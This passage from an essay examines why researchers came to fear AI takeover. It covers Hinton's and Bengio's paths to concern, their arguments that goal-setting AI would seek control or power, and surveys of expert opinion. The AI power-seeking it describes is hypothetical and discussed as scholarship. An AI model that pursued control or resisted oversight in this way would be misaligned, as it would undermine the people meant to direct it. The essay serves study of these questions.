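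Lawyers and companies in a dispute chose which emails to publish. The people who wrote the emails had been bargaining over shares and titles, so an accusation of dictatorship was also a negotiating move. The emails give only limited support to the idea of deliberate silence. OpenAI's first public announcement had already said that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible, so the founders did not hide the general issue, though they kept their suspicions of each other private.

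### Bengio and Hinton

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton came to worry about AI by another route. They spent decades researching neural networks at universities in Montreal and Toronto, though Hinton also worked for Google from 2013 to 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their neural network research, and none of the three came from the Singularity Institute's circle.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but recent language models changed his mind. His main technical reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can study different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so each copy gains what all the others learned. People have to explain things to each other slowly in words. He also argued that a system able to set its own subgoals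 would find that more control helps with almost any task.

The first argument comes from how engineers train neural networks, and it resembles Good's 1962 remark that close communication makes it hard to say whether there is one machine or several. The second argument is instrumental convergence. Hinton did not rely on there being only one machine, either. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, he considered several superintelligences competing for computing power and suspected that the most aggressive would win.

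Bengio changed his mind a few months after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He has written that ChatGPT made him revise his estimate of how soon machines might match people, and that he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. In 2023 he described how a "rogue" AI might arise, either because somebody deliberately gave it a destructive goal or because a harmless-looking goal led it to seek power. His later proposed remedy, "Scientist AI", is a design for a single system that explains and predicts without having goals of its own.

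Both men have also warned about the power AI could give some people over others. Hinton said in his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024 that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first, and he has predicted that AI under capitalism will make a few people much richer and most people poorer. Bengio thinks that control of very capable AI could give a government or company enough power to end democracy. In 2023 he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories overseen by several countries, partly so that no single group could abuse what they built.

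So people can reach agent-centred fears without belonging to the early AI-risk circle, and can hold them alongside fears about companies. This weakens the claim that the circle's social position was necessary. It doesn't show that Bengio and Hinton discovered the argument independently, because Bostrom and others had been publishing it for years and Bengio had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the subject. If "social position" means being an affluent white man, as in Crawford's criticism, then Bengio and Hinton share it with the earlier writers. So does LeCun, who dismisses the fear of a takeover.

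### What surveys can add

Surveys could test the explanations on hundreds of ordinary researchers instead of a handful of famous people. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, published in 2025, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. A gap that large could support an explanation based on social position. But a woman who expects a bad effect might be thinking of discrimination, unemployment or a hostile machine, so the figures don't show which danger she would study.

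Region may affect beliefs about timing. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues analysed answers from 352 machine-learning researchers. Researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in about 74. These forecasts concern when such machines will arrive, not how fast they would then improve.

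Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), fits the explanation from theory more closely. Field found one group that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least concerned about the danger knew least about such ideas. Learning the theory may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the theory, and a single survey can't show which.

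The question in the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers was more useful because its five scenarios included both a single AI and several. But 75 replies are too few to compare groups reliably. For example, if 15 replies had come from women and 40% of those women had put war first, the margin of error would have been about 25 percentage points.

### What the cases can't separate

Eight cases are a small sample, and the people in them influenced each other. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky for years, and OpenAI's founders had read Bostrom. Hindsight also affects the choice of cases, since Hutter and Critch attract attention partly because they did something unexpected with the theory.

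Exceptions are stronger evidence when they turn up in a random sample than when someone searches for them. Suppose that on one hypothesis 70% of people who use utility theory begin with one agent, and on another only 40% do. Someone picked at random is then twice as likely to begin with several agents on the second hypothesis (60%) as on the first (30%). Three randomly picked people who all begin with several agents would shift even odds to eight to one in favor of the second. But a historian who searches for three exceptions will probably find them on either hypothesis, so they hardly change the odds, though they still refute the claim that the theory always leads to one agent.

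People are also drawn to theories that suit them. A student who likes exact problems may choose mathematics, enjoy utility theory and make friends who enjoy it too. Her temperament would then have shaped both her theory and her social circle. A historian can't separate the effects of the two the way an experimenter could by assigning people to theories at random.

The belief that one project would pull far ahead distinguishes the cases better than theory or position does. Yudkowsky and Bostrom believed this and concentrated on one machine, while Hanson, Hibbard and Hutter did not and wrote about many agents. Someone with no interest in utility theory and no connection to the Singularity Institute could adopt the single-agent picture for this reason alone.

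The belief in fast progress needs its own explanation, and both of the other causes might contribute to it. A programmer who has seen one improvement double the speed of a program may find sudden progress easier to believe in than an economist who studies how slowly inventions spread. Expecting fast progress is not enough by itself to produce the single-agent picture, since Good expected an intelligence explosion and still described many machines.
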